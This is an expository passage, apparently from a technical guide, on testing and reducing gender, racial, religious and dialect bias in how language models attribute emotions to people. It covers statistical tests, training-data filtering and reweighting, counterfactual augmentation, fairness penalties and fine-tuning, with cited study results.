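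For Group B, this gives (0.73 + 0.90 − 1) / (0.85 + 0.90 − 1) = 0.84, the correct figure. Each group needs its own labelled sample. Fiedler compared models rather than social groups, but the arithmetic is the same. In one test on biology questions, the judges graded one model's answers much more accurately than the other's, and using the same correction for both models gave a confident but wrong result about which model was better.

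The correction also becomes unstable when the denominator is close to zero, which happens when the judge is barely better than guessing. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) adds that the margin of error must account for both the number of replies tested and the number that people labelled.

### Deciding whether a gap is real

The two copies of a scenario form a pair, so a test should use the difference between their scores. This removes the variation in scores between sad and cheerful scenarios. In an invented example, scores have a standard deviation of 0.30 in each group, and the differences within pairs have a standard deviation of 0.20. With 100 scenarios, the standard error of the gap is √(0.30²/100 + 0.30²/100) = 0.042 without pairing and 0.20/√100 = 0.020 with it.

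The number of scenarios matters most. A thousand replies to each of ten scenarios give precise measurements for those ten but little information about other scenarios. The bootstrap method can account for this by drawing scenarios at random from the test set, with repeats allowed and each pair kept together, and recalculating the gap. After several thousand rounds, the middle 95% of the results form a confidence interval.

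Measures built from absolute differences can never be negative, so even two batches of replies to the same prompt would show a gap above zero. In one condition tested by Feng and colleagues, the gap between genders was only 0.010, with an interval from 0.002 to 0.187. That interval would exclude zero even if the model treated men and women identically. A fairer check is to shuffle the group labels within each scenario many times and count how often chance alone produces a gap as large as the real one.

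Testing many groups and emotions produces false alarms. Feng and colleagues examined 144 changes in the gap with 95% intervals and did not adjust for the number of comparisons, so about seven would look significant even if nothing had changed. The simplest adjustment, Bonferroni's, divides the usual threshold of 0.05 by the number of tests, giving 0.00035 here, but it can miss real gaps. The less strict Benjamini–Hochberg method sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest, finds the last one that is no greater than 0.05 × its rank / m, and counts that result and all those before it as significant. This keeps the expected share of false alarms among the significant results to about 5%. Choosing a few main comparisons before testing also reduces false alarms.

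A non-significant result does not show that groups receive equal treatment, since a small test can miss a large gap. To show that a gap is acceptably small, the whole confidence interval must lie within the limit set by the standard. Suppose the limit is 0.2 points on a five-point scale of usefulness:

| Confidence interval for the gap (invented) | Significant? | Shown to be within the limit? |
|---|---|---|
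| −0.15 to 0.35 | No | No |
| −0.05 to 0.12 | No | Yes |
| 0.03 to 0.12 | Yes | Yes |

The first model might have a gap well over the limit. The third has a real gap, but the standard allows it. Even a precise result applies only to the groups, markers and situations in the test, and Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues warn that a clean result can give a false sense of security.

Strict limits can require a lot of text. The earlier example set a three-point limit on the gap between the percentages of men and women portrayed as angry in stories. If about half the characters are angry and the stories are independent, a developer needs roughly 2,100 stories per gender to get an interval of plus or minus three points. Even then, the model would pass only if the measured gap were zero.

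## Changing the data a model learns from

When a test confirms a gap between groups, the text the model learned from may be the cause. A developer who controls that text can change it in several ways, and the right one depends on how the text is skewed.

### How skewed text becomes skewed emotion

In *Blacks is to Anger as Whites is to Joy?*, Kadan, P. and colleagues (2023) searched text used to train older models such as BERT and GPT-2. The text came from Wikipedia, the online book collection BookCorpus, and samples of two web collections, WebText and C4. They listed 735 words for anger, fear, joy and sadness, and several hundred words associated with social groups, such as "Quran" for Muslims. Whenever a sentence contained words from both lists, they counted that emotion once for that group. The table shows what share of each group's total was fear or joy.

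| Collection | Fear: Christian / Muslim / Jewish | Joy: Christian / Muslim / Jewish |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 10% / 17% / 16% | 52% / 36% / 42% |
| BookCorpus | 15% / 21% / 16% | 51% / 45% / 41% |
| WebText sample | 17% / 36% / 28% | 48% / 25% / 28% |
| C4 sample | 9% / 23% / 20% | 68% / 44% / 46% |

If "afraid" often appears near "Muslim" in the training text, a model will tend to give "afraid" a higher probability near "Muslim". It makes little difference whether the original sentences described frightened Muslims or other people's fear of them.

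The gender gaps were much smaller and sometimes went against the stereotype. In Wikipedia, sadness made up 34% of the total for men and 31% for women. In BookCorpus, anger made up 18% for men and 16% for women, and sadness made up 20% for both. These counts don't explain why models consistently assigned anger to men and sadness to women in the ISEAR tests. The method may be too crude, because it ignores who has the feeling. For example, "His anger made her sad" counts once toward anger and once toward sadness for both genders.

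BookCorpus, a collection of novels, is less than a third as large as the Wikipedia text but contains 1.3 times as many emotion words. Fiction therefore probably has more influence on the emotion a model learns than you would expect from its size, so it makes sense for a developer looking for skewed emotion to check novels before encyclopedia articles.

Kadan and colleagues then fine-tuned four models to detect emotions and compared their answers on matched sentences. In one example, the label was "joy" when Tasha fell in love with a Christian man's looks and "fear" when the man was Muslim. Religion produced the largest differences in the models' answers, as it had in the text. GPT-2 gave higher fear scores to sentences about Muslims, which matches the pattern in WebText. But T5, a Google model trained on C4, gave higher fear scores to sentences about Christians, the opposite of the pattern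 in C4. Counts of this kind are a warning sign, but they don't reliably predict what a particular model will do.

Retraining gives better evidence of cause. *Pythia* (2023) reports an experiment in which researchers repeated the last 7% of pretraining for open models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights. They changed masculine pronouns to feminine ones and kept the rest of the text and its order the same. On a test of how models link pronouns to occupations, every model became less stereotyped, and the largest went past neutral and favoured the opposite of the stereotype. This overshoot is unsurprising, since the swap went only one way. The experiment tested associations with jobs rather than feelings, but it shows that changing a small, late part of the training text can change what a model associates with a group.

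### Whose writing is missing

Training data can also be skewed by what it lacks. *A Survey on Fairness in Large Language Models* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2024) uses "sampling bias" for a difference between the mix of groups in the training data and the mix in the data the model is later used on. Gallegos and colleagues use "erasure" for the omission of a group's language and experiences.

In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) searched 12 open pretraining datasets for African American Language, their name for the dialect in the tweet study. A classifier found it in 0.07% of C4's documents. The share ranged from 0.0009% in FineWeb-Edu, which includes only educational pages, to 0.18% in RedPajama-v2, which is lightly filtered. These figures may be too high, because three native speakers who checked samples from C4 recognized the dialect in fewer than half of the documents the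 classifier had picked.

Much of the rest was not everyday speech. About 12% of the C4 documents overlapped with hip-hop lyrics. The speakers thought 51% of the texts in which they recognized the dialect were unlikely to come from a native speaker, and some were corporate social media posts imitating it. This text contains many examples of performance and very few of private conversation, such as someone telling a sister about a bad day. That might help explain why models mistake banter for anger, but Deas and colleagues did not test any model trained on the text.

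### Filtering harmful text

Filtering removes text that seems likely to teach a model contempt or hostility. A careful developer would do it in five steps:

1. Choose a scorer. It may be a list of banned words, a toxicity classifier, or a "quality" classifier that compares each page with a trusted source such as Wikipedia.
2. Decide whether to remove sentences or whole documents, and at what score.
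3. Run the filter on a sample and count how much it removes for each group and dialect.
4. Ask people, including members of the affected groups, to read some of the removed text.
5. Train one small model on the filtered text and another on text that has lost the same amount at random.

In *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs*, Trhlik, Caines and Buttery (2026) separated the effect of removing toxic text from the effect of having less text. They trained a small BERT-like model from scratch on about 100 million words, in which about 3.4% of the sentences were toxic or hateful. Removing those sentences reduced stereotyping markedly and language ability slightly. Removing the same number of harmless sentences reduced language ability as much but reduced stereotyping less. The researchers measured stereotyping with StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, two benchmarks that test whether a model prefers stereotyped sentences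 to alternatives, so the result may not carry over to emotional text.

Filters also remove mentions of some groups more than others. Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, ran seven filters on web pages and counted the mentions of named people each removed. The table shows the share of each group's mentions that four of the filters removed. "Post-colonial" here covers people from formerly colonized countries and minorities such as African Americans.

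| Filter | Western men | Western women | Post-colonial men | Post-colonial women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word list used for C4 | 2.3% | 4.2% | 1.6% | 3.0% |
| Toxicity classifier used for the Dolma collection | 0.3% | 0.9% | 0.3% | 0.7% |
| Similarity to Wikipedia | 15.1% | 12.7% | 17.2% | 11.2% |
| Similarity to OpenWebText | 44.6% | 33.1% | 42.6% | 33.4% |

The word list, which mostly contains sexual vocabulary, removed mentions of women at nearly twice the rate it removed mentions of men. The two quality filters removed a larger share of mentions of men, but they were poor at removing toxicity. The Wikipedia filter kept about nine-tenths of the sentences that other filters had flagged as harmful.

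A later audit, *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026), examined sentences that at least one of four filters had flagged. The C4 word list accounted for 77% of those mentioning transgender people and 49% of those mentioning cisgender people. A list of slurs showed a small difference in the other direction. These are shares of flagged sentences, so they don't show how much of all writing about transgender people the filters remove. Two students then read 500 sentences and would have kept 88.5% of what the filters flagged. That figure is rough because the sample deliberately included many sentences on which the filters disagreed.

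Deas and colleagues tested 16 filters on web text, and 13 were more likely to remove African American Language than the English associated with white Americans. The loss is particularly serious for emotional text because someone who describes how it felt to be called a slur will often repeat the slur, and a word list can't distinguish that account from an attack. The students in the 2026 audit wanted to keep some sentences because they were first-person testimony of this kind.

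One reply to this criticism is that some of the lost text was not worth keeping. Deas and colleagues found that C4's word list removed many passages that native speakers thought inappropriate or stereotyped. Another is that restoring more dialect would also bring back more lyrics and imitations, and collecting private conversations without consent would create a new harm. Deas and colleagues also cite a study in which African American users preferred chatbots that wrote in mainstream English, so a model may need to understand the dialect much more often than it needs to write it.

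Another approach is to keep the toxic text and correct the model later. *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025) describes models pretrained on clean web text mixed with increasing amounts of text from 4chan, an abusive forum. The added text made the pretrained models more toxic, but up to a certain amount of it, they became less toxic after steering than models trained on cleaner data. This is probably because a model has to represent toxicity clearly before anyone can suppress it. The approach suits only developers who are sure they will make the later correction, and toxicity is a different problem from attributing different feelings to widows and widowers.

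The best compromise is to use a filter to find candidates and then judge them in context, but using a newer model for that judgement may not remove the skew. In the 2026 audit, Meta's Llama Guard, which was built to detect unsafe text, flagged 30% of the sentences mentioning women and 19% of those mentioning men.

### Reweighting groups

Instead of removing text, a developer can make some passages count more during training. The aim is to break the link between group and emotion without changing how common either is. A standard formula does this:

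weight = (share of the group × share of the emotion) / share of passages with both

Suppose a collection contains 1,000 passages about quarrels, with these invented counts:

| | Passages | Weight | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Angry women | 100 | (0.4 × 0.5) / 0.1 = 2.00 | 200 |
| Sad women | 300 | (0.4 × 0.5) / 0.3 = 0.67 | 200 |
| Angry men | 400 | (0.6 × 0.5) / 0.4 = 0.75 | 300 |
| Sad men | 200 | (0.6 × 0.5) / 0.2 = 1.50 | 300 |

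After weighting, each gender is angry half the time. There are still more men than women, and correcting that would need a second adjustment.

Weighting passages doesn't change their wording, so it can't produce an ungrammatical or absurd sentence. But someone must first label who feels what in every passage, and if a biased emotion classifier does the labeling, the weights will be biased too. The labels also have to be specific. Wikipedia's overall totals for men and women are already close, so weights based on those totals would change very little. Rare groups are the hardest to handle because there are so few examples to weight. If a collection has only five stories about angry disabled women, a weight of 40 trains the model on the same five stories over and over.

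### Counterfactual data augmentation

Augmentation supplies the missing combinations by rewriting passages that already exist. Take this invented one:

"When Emily heard that her father had died, she locked herself in the bathroom and wept. Her husband made tea. 'She was always Daddy's girl,' said her aunt."

The developer needs a list of paired words, a list of paired names and a program that can parse a sentence. "Her" becomes "his" in "her father" but "him" in "they told her", so a simple search-and-replace will make mistakes. Swapping every gendered word gives:

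"When Jacob heard that his mother had died, he locked himself in the bathroom and wept. His wife made tea. 'He was always Mummy's boy,' said his uncle."

Swapping gendered words in the training text gives the model an example of a man weeping behind a locked door, as intended. But the swap also turns "Daddy's girl", which is affectionate, into "Mummy's boy", which is usually an insult. A person or a second program has to catch such phrases.

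Developers also have to choose whose gender to swap. Swapping everyone's, as here, also changes which parent died. Swapping only Emily's keeps the father but gives Jacob a husband. Stories about same-sex couples are worth having, but if they all come from swaps, the model will learn about gay men's marriages from passages originally written about straight women's marriages.

The developer then trains on both versions (two-sided augmentation) or only on the new one (one-sided). If 300 passages show women weeping and 100 show men weeping, the two-sided method produces 400 of each. The one-sided method produces 100 of women and 300 of men, which reverses the bias. A variant called counterfactual data substitution replaces randomly chosen passages with their swapped versions instead of adding copies, so the collection stays the same size.

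### Where swapping fails

Some passages can't sensibly be swapped because they describe experiences that belong mainly to one group. A passage about a woman's fear during pregnancy can't be rewritten with her husband pregnant, and a passage about his own fear would need different events. The swapping program should skip such passages, but this leaves stories about pregnancy, miscarriage and birth as skewed as before.

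Swapping the gender in a sentence is harder in the many languages where other words must agree with the noun. In Spanish, "La viuda estaba sola y cansada" (the widow was alone and tired) becomes "El viudo estaba solo y cansado". The article, the noun and both adjectives change, so a program that changed only the noun would train the model on ungrammatical Spanish. *Context-Aware Counterfactual Data Augmentation for Gender Bias Mitigation in Language Models* (Parihar, Parde and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier method by Zmigrod and colleagues that produces grammatical swaps in such languages.

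When names are swapped to change a character's gender, each name should be paired with one that has similar associations of race, age and class. Replacing Lakisha with Jacob, for example, also changes the character's apparent race. Sometimes only the last name should change, as with Harpreet Kaur and Harpreet Singh, which are typical names for a Sikh woman and a Sikh man.

The hardest failures are swapped sentences that are still grammatical but in which the event means something different. A woman frightened by footsteps behind her at night may be responding to a different risk than a man on the same street. A stranger who pulls off a woman's hijab commits an assault with a religious meaning, which is lost if the sentence is changed to be about a Christian man's hat. The written standard should settle these cases in advance by allowing a swap only where the situation would justify the same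 feelings for both groups.

### Measured effects of augmentation

Parihar and colleagues compared plain gender swaps with swaps that add context. They took news commentary, swapped the gendered words and had Llama 3 rewrite each sentence with more context. They then dropped the 30% of rewrites that were most ambiguous to the model they wanted to correct. To measure ambiguity, they generated several rephrasings of each sentence and checked whether these agreed in meaning. They then trained five small models further on the results. The table gives the StereoSet scores for two of them.

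| Model and data | Stereotype score (50 is neutral) | Language score (100 is best) |
|---|---|---|
| BERT, no correction | 60.0 | 79.9 |
| BERT, plain swaps | 58.6 | 68.4 |
| BERT, swaps with context | 57.8 | 78.7 |
| GPT-2, no correction | 63.2 | 77.5 |
| GPT-2, plain swaps | 57.3 | 69.6 |
| GPT-2, swaps with context | 56.1 | 75.3 |

The added context reduced stereotyping by only about one point more than plain swaps did. Its main benefit was that the models kept most of their language ability, which plain swaps had badly damaged.

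Trhlik and colleagues applied augmentation from the start of pretraining. They added a gender-swapped copy of every sentence with a gendered word, which made their collection 59% larger. The model learned more slowly at first but ended close to its usual ability, with clearly less stereotyping. When they duplicated random sentences instead, stereotyping fell only a little, so most of the improvement came from the swaps. Another method, in which a language model rewrote the collection and changed references to gender and race at random, reduced stereotyping further and slightly improved language ability.

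Copying every relevant sentence in a collection of trillions of tokens would take a lot of computation. The Pythia experiment suggests that altering the data in only the last part of pretraining could be enough. A developer without access to pretraining can augment a small fine-tuning set instead.

All these results come from stereotype tests on small or old models. Nobody appears to have pretrained a large 2025 or 2026 model on data altered in any of these ways and then measured bias in its stories, condolences or supportive replies.

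### Adding written or generated examples

Developers can add new examples to cover cases that swapping can't, such as a father's grief after a miscarriage or an ordinary conversation in African American Language. Paid writers from the groups concerned are the best source because they know which details are true to life and can consent to the use of their work. But hiring them is slow and expensive, so developers often ask a language model to write the examples instead.

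The generated text then carries that model's biases. In the story tests described earlier, five of six models gave women more emotion words than men. If a developer uses such a model to generate 5,000 stories about grieving men and 5,000 about grieving women, the men may still chop wood in silence while the women sob on the phone. A model trained on these stories would learn that difference, even though the data contains equal numbers of each.

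Trhlik and colleagues may have seen something similar. When they had Llama 3.3 rewrite toxic sentences politely instead of deleting them, stereotyping fell surprisingly little. They suspect the rewriting brought in Llama's own biases. The same could happen when a model adds "context" to swapped sentences. The model might, for example, give one gender trembling hands and the other clenched fists.

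The safest design leaves the person's demographic group out of the prompt. The developer picks a situation and an emotion at random, has the model write about "Person A", and then assigns a name and gender at random. Because the group is assigned after the story is written, it cannot influence the story. This works for a story about an unpaid loan, but not for one about a funeral at a mosque, where the person's religion is part of the story.

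Before using any synthetic set, a developer should check it:

1. Count the finished texts for each group. A generator that refuses requests about some religions will leave gaps.
2. Compare the emotions given to each group, with a scorer that separates anger from sadness and that has passed its own swap test.
3. Hide the names, pronouns and other group words, and ask people or a classifier to guess the group. With 400 texts split evenly between two groups, chance alone would usually give between 45% and 55% correct. A score of 70% means that the stories still differ in some way, and the developer should find out how.
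4. Ask members of each group to read a sample for false notes, especially in dialect.
5. Check what any automatic quality filter threw away. Parihar and colleagues acknowledge that their ambiguity filter may discard valuable complex examples, and it could also discard unfamiliar dialects.
6. Train a small model with the set and another with the same amount of ordinary text, then run the bias test on both.

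Small models can be useful stand-ins for larger ones in this last step. When Trhlik and colleagues applied a range of other corrections to their small model and to BERT, the changes in bias and ability had a correlation of 0.98 between the two models. Both models fill in missing words rather than write replies, so the developer of a supportive chatbot should run the trial on a small model that can hold a conversation, then repeat the test on the full-sized one before release.

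## Adding a fairness term to the training objective

A developer can also leave the training text as it is and change what training tries to achieve. Training normally minimizes the next-token loss, which is high when the model gave a low probability to the token that actually came next. A fairness term adds a second cost when the model treats the two halves of a counterfactual pair differently:

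L(x) = L_LM(x) + λ × D(h(x), h(x′))

- x is a passage up to and including a group word, such as "My friend is a baker", and x′ is the same passage with another group word, such as "designer".
- L_LM(x) is the next-token loss on the original passage.
- h(x) is the model's internal representation of the passage, and D is the distance between the two representations.
- λ (lambda) is the penalty weight, which the developer chooses.

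Suppose the next-token loss is 2.9 and the distance is 0.02. With a weight of 1, the total is 2.92, and the penalty hardly affects training. With a weight of 100, the total is 4.9, and the penalty makes up about 40% of it.

### Penalizing differences in sentiment

Huang and colleagues used this formula to make a model's continuations equally positive whichever country, occupation or name appeared in the prompt. The most direct penalty, the distance between the two sets of sentiment scores, would have required too much computation during training. Measuring that distance in their final test took 1,000 continuations of up to 50 tokens for every prompt. Doing the same in training would mean generating up to 100,000 tokens for each pair of prompts, and their news model went through about 800,000 passages in the debiasing stage alone.

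They therefore compared hidden states, the activations that a passage produces in the model's layers. The probabilities of all later tokens depend on these states, so two passages with the same hidden states would lead to the same range of continuations.

The embedding penalty is 1 minus the cosine similarity of the two hidden states, so the penalty is 0 when the states point in the same direction. The researchers averaged only the model's last two layers, because later layers capture more of a passage's meaning and averaging many layers made the differences too small to be useful.

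This penalty discourages every difference between the hidden states for a baker and a designer, including harmless ones. A sentiment penalty instead passes both hidden states through a small sentiment classifier and compares the results. If the classifier picked out sentiment perfectly, the model could still write about bread for the baker and logos for the designer without being penalized.

Training had three steps:

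1. Train a language model in the usual way.
2. Train the sentiment classifier on the model's hidden states. A commercial sentiment service supplied the labels, and the researchers kept only clearly positive or negative sentences.
3. Continue training the language model, with the penalty, on passages that contain one of the chosen countries, occupations or names.

The researchers did this with a model of 708 million weights trained on news articles and one of 257 million weights trained on Wikipedia. They used 10 countries, 29 occupations and 34 first names. The test prompts never appeared in training.

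### Fairness against relevance

Both penalties reduced the sentiment gap, and a larger weight usually reduced it further. The gap also shrank when people rated the text. For designers and accountants, the distance between the two sets of ratings fell from 0.333 to 0.056 with the sentiment penalty. For Libya and Iceland, it fell from 0.291 to 0.155. People rated only 50 sentences per prompt. The researchers had also picked countries that drew unusually positive or negative text, so most pairs of countries would start with a smaller gap.

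The table shows the results for the text about countries. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts real text, and lower is better. "Related" is the share of continuations close in meaning to the prompt, and "Names country" is the share that mention the country.

| Penalty and weight | News: perplexity | News: related | News: names country | Wikipedia: perplexity | Wikipedia: related | Wikipedia: names country |
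|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.9 | 33.9% | 23.0% | 18.9 | 49.5% | 31.1% |
| Embedding, 1 | 18.0 | 29.7% | 20.9% | 19.4 | 36.4% | 8.0% |
| Embedding, 10 | 18.1 | 25.7% | 16.7% | 19.5 | 35.1% | 6.4% |
| Embedding, 100 | 18.1 | 24.2% | 15.1% | 19.6 | 26.9% | 4.3% |
| Sentiment, 10 | 17.9 | 33.7% | 21.7% | 19.4 | 34.4% | 10.9% |
| Sentiment, 100 | 18.0 | 29.0% | 19.6% | 19.4 | 29.7% | 5.2% |
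| Sentiment, 1,000 | 18.1 | 23.7% | 12.8% | 19.5 | 24.2% | 2.1% |

Huang and colleagues had foreseen that the easiest way for a model to reduce a strong penalty is to ignore the group word, so that text about a country is no longer about that country. In an extreme case, they set the embedding penalty to 1,000 and asked for text about a new job as a sheriff and as a designer. Using the same random draws, the model began both texts with the same nonsense about "a hiring and replication at the SureStart".

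Perplexity hardly rose as the text became less relevant. In the news model, the strongest sentiment penalty cut mentions of the country by nearly half but raised perplexity by only 0.2. A developer therefore needs a separate test of relevance. A sensible procedure is to train with several penalty weights and choose the smallest that meets the written standard.

The sentiment penalty worked better than the embedding penalty, leaving a smaller sentiment gap at a similar level of relevance. The difference was clearest for first names in the Wikipedia model, where 53.5% of continuations originally mentioned the name. With a weight of 100, this fell to 0.2% under the embedding penalty but only to 49.0% under the sentiment penalty.

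The embedding penalty pushes a model towards the group-blindness standard described earlier, while the sentiment penalty comes closer to enforcing equal emotion. It can't fully enforce that standard because sentiment scores don't separate anger from sadness. Huang and colleagues note that other classifiers could replace the sentiment classifier, so a developer could use one that separates emotions. Any bias in that classifier would then affect training as well as testing.

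### Adversarial training

Adversarial training replaces the fixed distance with a second network that predicts the group from the main model's hidden states or output. The developer alternates between training the second network to predict the group more accurately and training the main model to make those predictions less accurate. When the predictions are no better than chance, the hidden states or output no longer contain information about the group that the second network can use.

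Removing every trace of gender would also remove words such as "actress". In *Mitigating Gender Bias for Neural Dialogue Generation with Adversarial Learning*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2020) therefore split each reply's representation into two parts, one meant to hold acceptable signs of gender and the other to hold everything else. They trained a small dialogue model so that a network could guess the gender from the first part but not from the second. They tested it on 30,000 pairs of messages that differed only in the gender of the person discussed. The table gives the results for a model trained on Twitter conversations.

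| Training | Offensive replies, man / woman | Positive replies, man / woman |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 17.5% / 22.3% | 12.2% / 4.6% |
| Embedding penalty | 24.1% / 24.1% | 5.2% / 5.2% |
| Adversarial | 12.8% / 13.3% | 3.3% / 2.9% |

The embedding penalty, here applied to the gender words themselves, closed the gap by producing almost identical replies, but these were more offensive to both groups than before. Adversarial training nearly closed the gap and reduced offensive replies, but it made positive replies rarer for both groups.

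These figures are a poor measure of support, as one example shows. When a message said that a "poor boy" was sick, the ordinary model replied that it was sorry to hear that. When the message was about a girl, it replied, "She's a good person." After adversarial training, the model called the boy "a very handsome man" and the girl "a beautiful woman". Neither of these replies offered sympathy, but the training method classed such words as acceptable signs of gender.

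### Equalizing token probabilities

A simpler penalty compares the probabilities of paired group words. Gallegos and colleagues describe a version by Qian and others from 2019, which averages over K pairs of words:

penalty = (1/K) × sum of |log(P(masculine word) / P(feminine word))|

Suppose a model continues "The one in tears was the" with "woman" 8% of the time and "man" 2% of the time. That pair adds |log(0.02/0.08)| = 1.39 to the sum, and would add nothing if the two words were equally likely. Reducing the sum affects which gender the model gives a crying character. It does not directly affect which emotion the model gives a character whose gender the prompt states, as in the quarrel example.

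The penalty has to compare the model's predictions after each group's version of the prompt. A common measure is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which averages the predictions for all the groups and calculates how far each group's predictions lie from that average. It is zero when all the groups' predictions are identical.

A fairness term can use a target other than equality. *LLM Bias Detection and Mitigation through the Lens of Desired Distributions* (2025) penalizes distance from a chosen mix of genders in each profession. A developer who adopted the reported-emotion standard could use survey data on emotions as the target, if reliable data existed.

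### Token penalties on newer models

Researchers still use these penalties, but mostly test them on older models or with stereotype benchmarks. The software package *FairLangProc* (2025) includes an embedding penalty and demonstrates its tools on BERT. *A Heuristic Perspective on Debiasing Language Models* (Lan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applied the Jensen–Shannon penalty to BERT, GPT-2 and Llama 2. Llama 2's gender score on the StereoSet benchmark fell from 70.6 to 55.5, where 50 is neutral.

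*Beyond Model Weights* (Saito, Oba and colleagues, 2026) tested token penalties on diffusion language models, which start with blanks and fill in several at a time. It used questions about two people where the text doesn't reveal the answer, and scored how far the model leaned towards the stereotyped person. Averaged over 11 kinds of bias, LLaDA-8B scored 0.171. Fine-tuning on correct answers reduced the score to 0.030, and adding a Jensen–Shannon penalty reduced it to 0.001. General knowledge and instruction-following did not decline significantly.

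Most of that improvement came from the fine-tuning rather than the penalty. The training and test questions also came from the same benchmark, so the result may not carry over to stories or supportive replies.

The results for dialect were less encouraging. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026) describes training models to judge a tweet in African American Vernacular English as they had judged a standard English tweet with the same meaning. The gap between the judgments of the two dialects shrank for half of the traits tested but grew for several positive ones, including intelligence and determination.

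### Moving the comparison into the reward

Reinforcement learning generates complete replies anyway, so it avoids much of the extra computation that led Huang and colleagues to use hidden states. Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026) at Meta took advantage of this in *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*. They built 2,582 pairs of prompts that differed only in race (Black or white) or gender (female or male). In 1,737 of them, the difference should not have affected the reply. They trained Qwen3-4B on such pairs, using rewards from a reward model, a program that scores replies.

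Ordinary reinforcement learning made the replies more helpful but less equal. To find out why, the researchers scored identical replies under both versions of a prompt. The reward model gave the higher score to the white version in 69% of comparisons and to the male version in 74%.

A constant bonus for white or male prompts would do no harm, because the training method only compares replies to the same prompt. But a reply also tended to score slightly higher under the prompt it was written for, which rewarded the model for tailoring its replies to race and gender.

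Eloundou and colleagues found that reinforcement learning greatly reduced gender stereotypes in OpenAI's models, the opposite of what Demir and colleagues found. The starting models may explain part of the difference. Demir and colleagues began with a model fine-tuned on 10,000 prompts that mentioned no people, so it had little bias to reduce. The two groups also used different rewards.

They then tried four corrections:

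| Correction | What it compares or combines | Typical remaining fault |
|---|---|---|
| Response matching | Next-token probabilities under both prompts | Inserted phrases about race or gender |
| Reward symmetrization | The average of a reply's scores under both prompts | Whole paragraphs of unrequested comment on race or gender |
| Reward expectation matching | Average scores of the replies to each prompt | Different advice, or a focus on identity |
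| Transformed reward expectation matching | The same averages, but with both sets of replies scored under one prompt | Unnecessary disclaimers or comments |

Response matching is the closest to the older penalties. It did well on multiple-choice tests but poorly in open-ended replies. In one pair, a white user and a Black user each asked how to reach a long-term savings goal. The model told the white user that race had no bearing on the matter, and referred the Black user to Black-led banks and churches. Yet the average divergence between the next-token probabilities was only 0.005, out of a maximum of about 0.69. The penalty compares predictions that follow the same preceding words, so a few small differences early in a reply can lead to very different replies while barely increasing the penalty.

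Matching rewards avoids this because it judges the reply as a whole. If μ and μ′ are the average scores of the replies to the two prompts, the penalty is:

½ × (μ − μ′)²

Harmless changes of wording add little to the fairness term as long as the scores stay similar. One weakness is that a reward model may score each prompt's replies on a different scale. The transformed version solves this by swapping the group words in the replies to one prompt, so that the reward model can score both sets of replies under the other prompt. It then repeats the comparison in the other direction.

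Three LLM judges gave the transformed version the best marks. They scored each reply's advice, the level of ability it assumed, unrequested comments, and tone, including warmth. The judges' agreement was only modestly above chance, so small differences between the methods mean little. None of the corrections restored the equal treatment the model had shown before reinforcement learning.

Doubling the penalty weight from 0.1 to 0.2 reduced the gap in yes-or-no decisions about people, but lowered general helpfulness and the judges' scores.

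Demir and colleagues also tested a fix for the failure that Huang and colleagues had predicted. They applied the penalty only to pairs where the group should not matter, and trained normally on requests where it should, such as one for notable female filmmakers. The model still used the group where it was relevant, and the quality of those replies did not drop. However, it did worse than a normally trained model on multiple-choice questions that called for treating groups differently. For emotional text, the same approach would mean penalizing differences in stories about an unpaid loan but not in replies about a funeral at a mosque.

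Another option is to correct the reward model before using it. In *Fairness Aware Reward Optimization*, Choi, Subramaniam and colleagues (2026) trained reward models to predict people's preferences about equally well for different demographic groups. Their method automatically raises the penalty weight while the gap between groups is larger than permitted. With the best of three fairness rules, the bias score of Google's Gemma 2 on ambiguous questions fell from 14.7 to 6.8, and accuracy changed by less than one point. The reward model chose among answers in these tests, so the scores do not show how a model trained on that reward would write.

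Fairness terms are therefore still used in preference training, but they now apply to the rewards for whole replies instead of to hidden states. The evidence comes from small models and general requests, and none of these studies tested condolences, supportive replies or stories about a quarrel. *C2PO* (2025) notes that fairness methods for preference training often need expensive group labels or hand-picked examples. The selective penalty also requires deciding, for every pair, whether the group should matter.

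## Fine-tuning and preference training

Developers who did not pretrain a model can often reduce its bias through fine-tuning or preference training. Both need far less text than pretraining, and a few hundred examples can noticeably change which emotions a model attributes to people.

### Supervised fine-tuning with small adapters

Supervised fine-tuning uses the same next-token loss as pretraining, but usually computes it only on the tokens of the reply, so the model learns to answer a message about a father's death rather than to write one. To reduce bias, the developer trains the model on both versions of a counterfactual pair, with replies that differ only in names and pronouns.

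Retraining every weight of a large model takes a lot of memory. A cheaper method, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), freezes the original weights and trains a small correction to some of the matrices, the tables of numbers that hold the weights:

W′ = W + (α / r) × B × A

- W is an original matrix, which stays the same, and W′ is the corrected one.
- B is a tall, narrow matrix with r columns, and A is a short, wide one with r rows. Their product is the same size as W.
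- r, the rank, is a small number such as 8, and α sets the strength of the correction.

One matrix in Mistral-7B has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, or about 16.8 million numbers. With a rank of 8, B and A together contain 2 × 4,096 × 8 = 65,536 numbers, or 0.4% as many. B starts as all zeros, so the model behaves exactly as before until training changes B. The developer can save the correction as a separate file and discard it if a later test shows it did harm.

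### Fine-tuning on swapped captions

*Gender Bias in Emotion Recognition by Large Language Models* (Herbert, Sun and colleagues, 2025) directly tested how six models attribute emotions to men and women. The researchers took 1,000 computer-generated photo captions describing who was pictured, where they were and what they were doing. They made a second version of each caption with the gender swapped and a third that said only "this person". They gave each model every version and asked it to choose any number of emotions the person probably felt from a list of 26. For each emotion, they used a chi-square test to check whether a model assigned it to men and women equally often.

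GPT-5-mini, DeepSeek and TinyLlama showed no significant difference on any label. GPT-4o-mini differed significantly on doubt, Mistral-7B on pleasure, and Llama 3.3 on anticipation and sensitivity. These are four significant results in 155 tests, and chance alone could produce about eight at the usual 5% threshold.

No model showed a significant gender difference for anger or sadness, the emotions with the clearest gender gap in the ISEAR tests. This may be because the models in this task judged someone else's emotions instead of taking on a male or female persona, and could list anger and sadness together.

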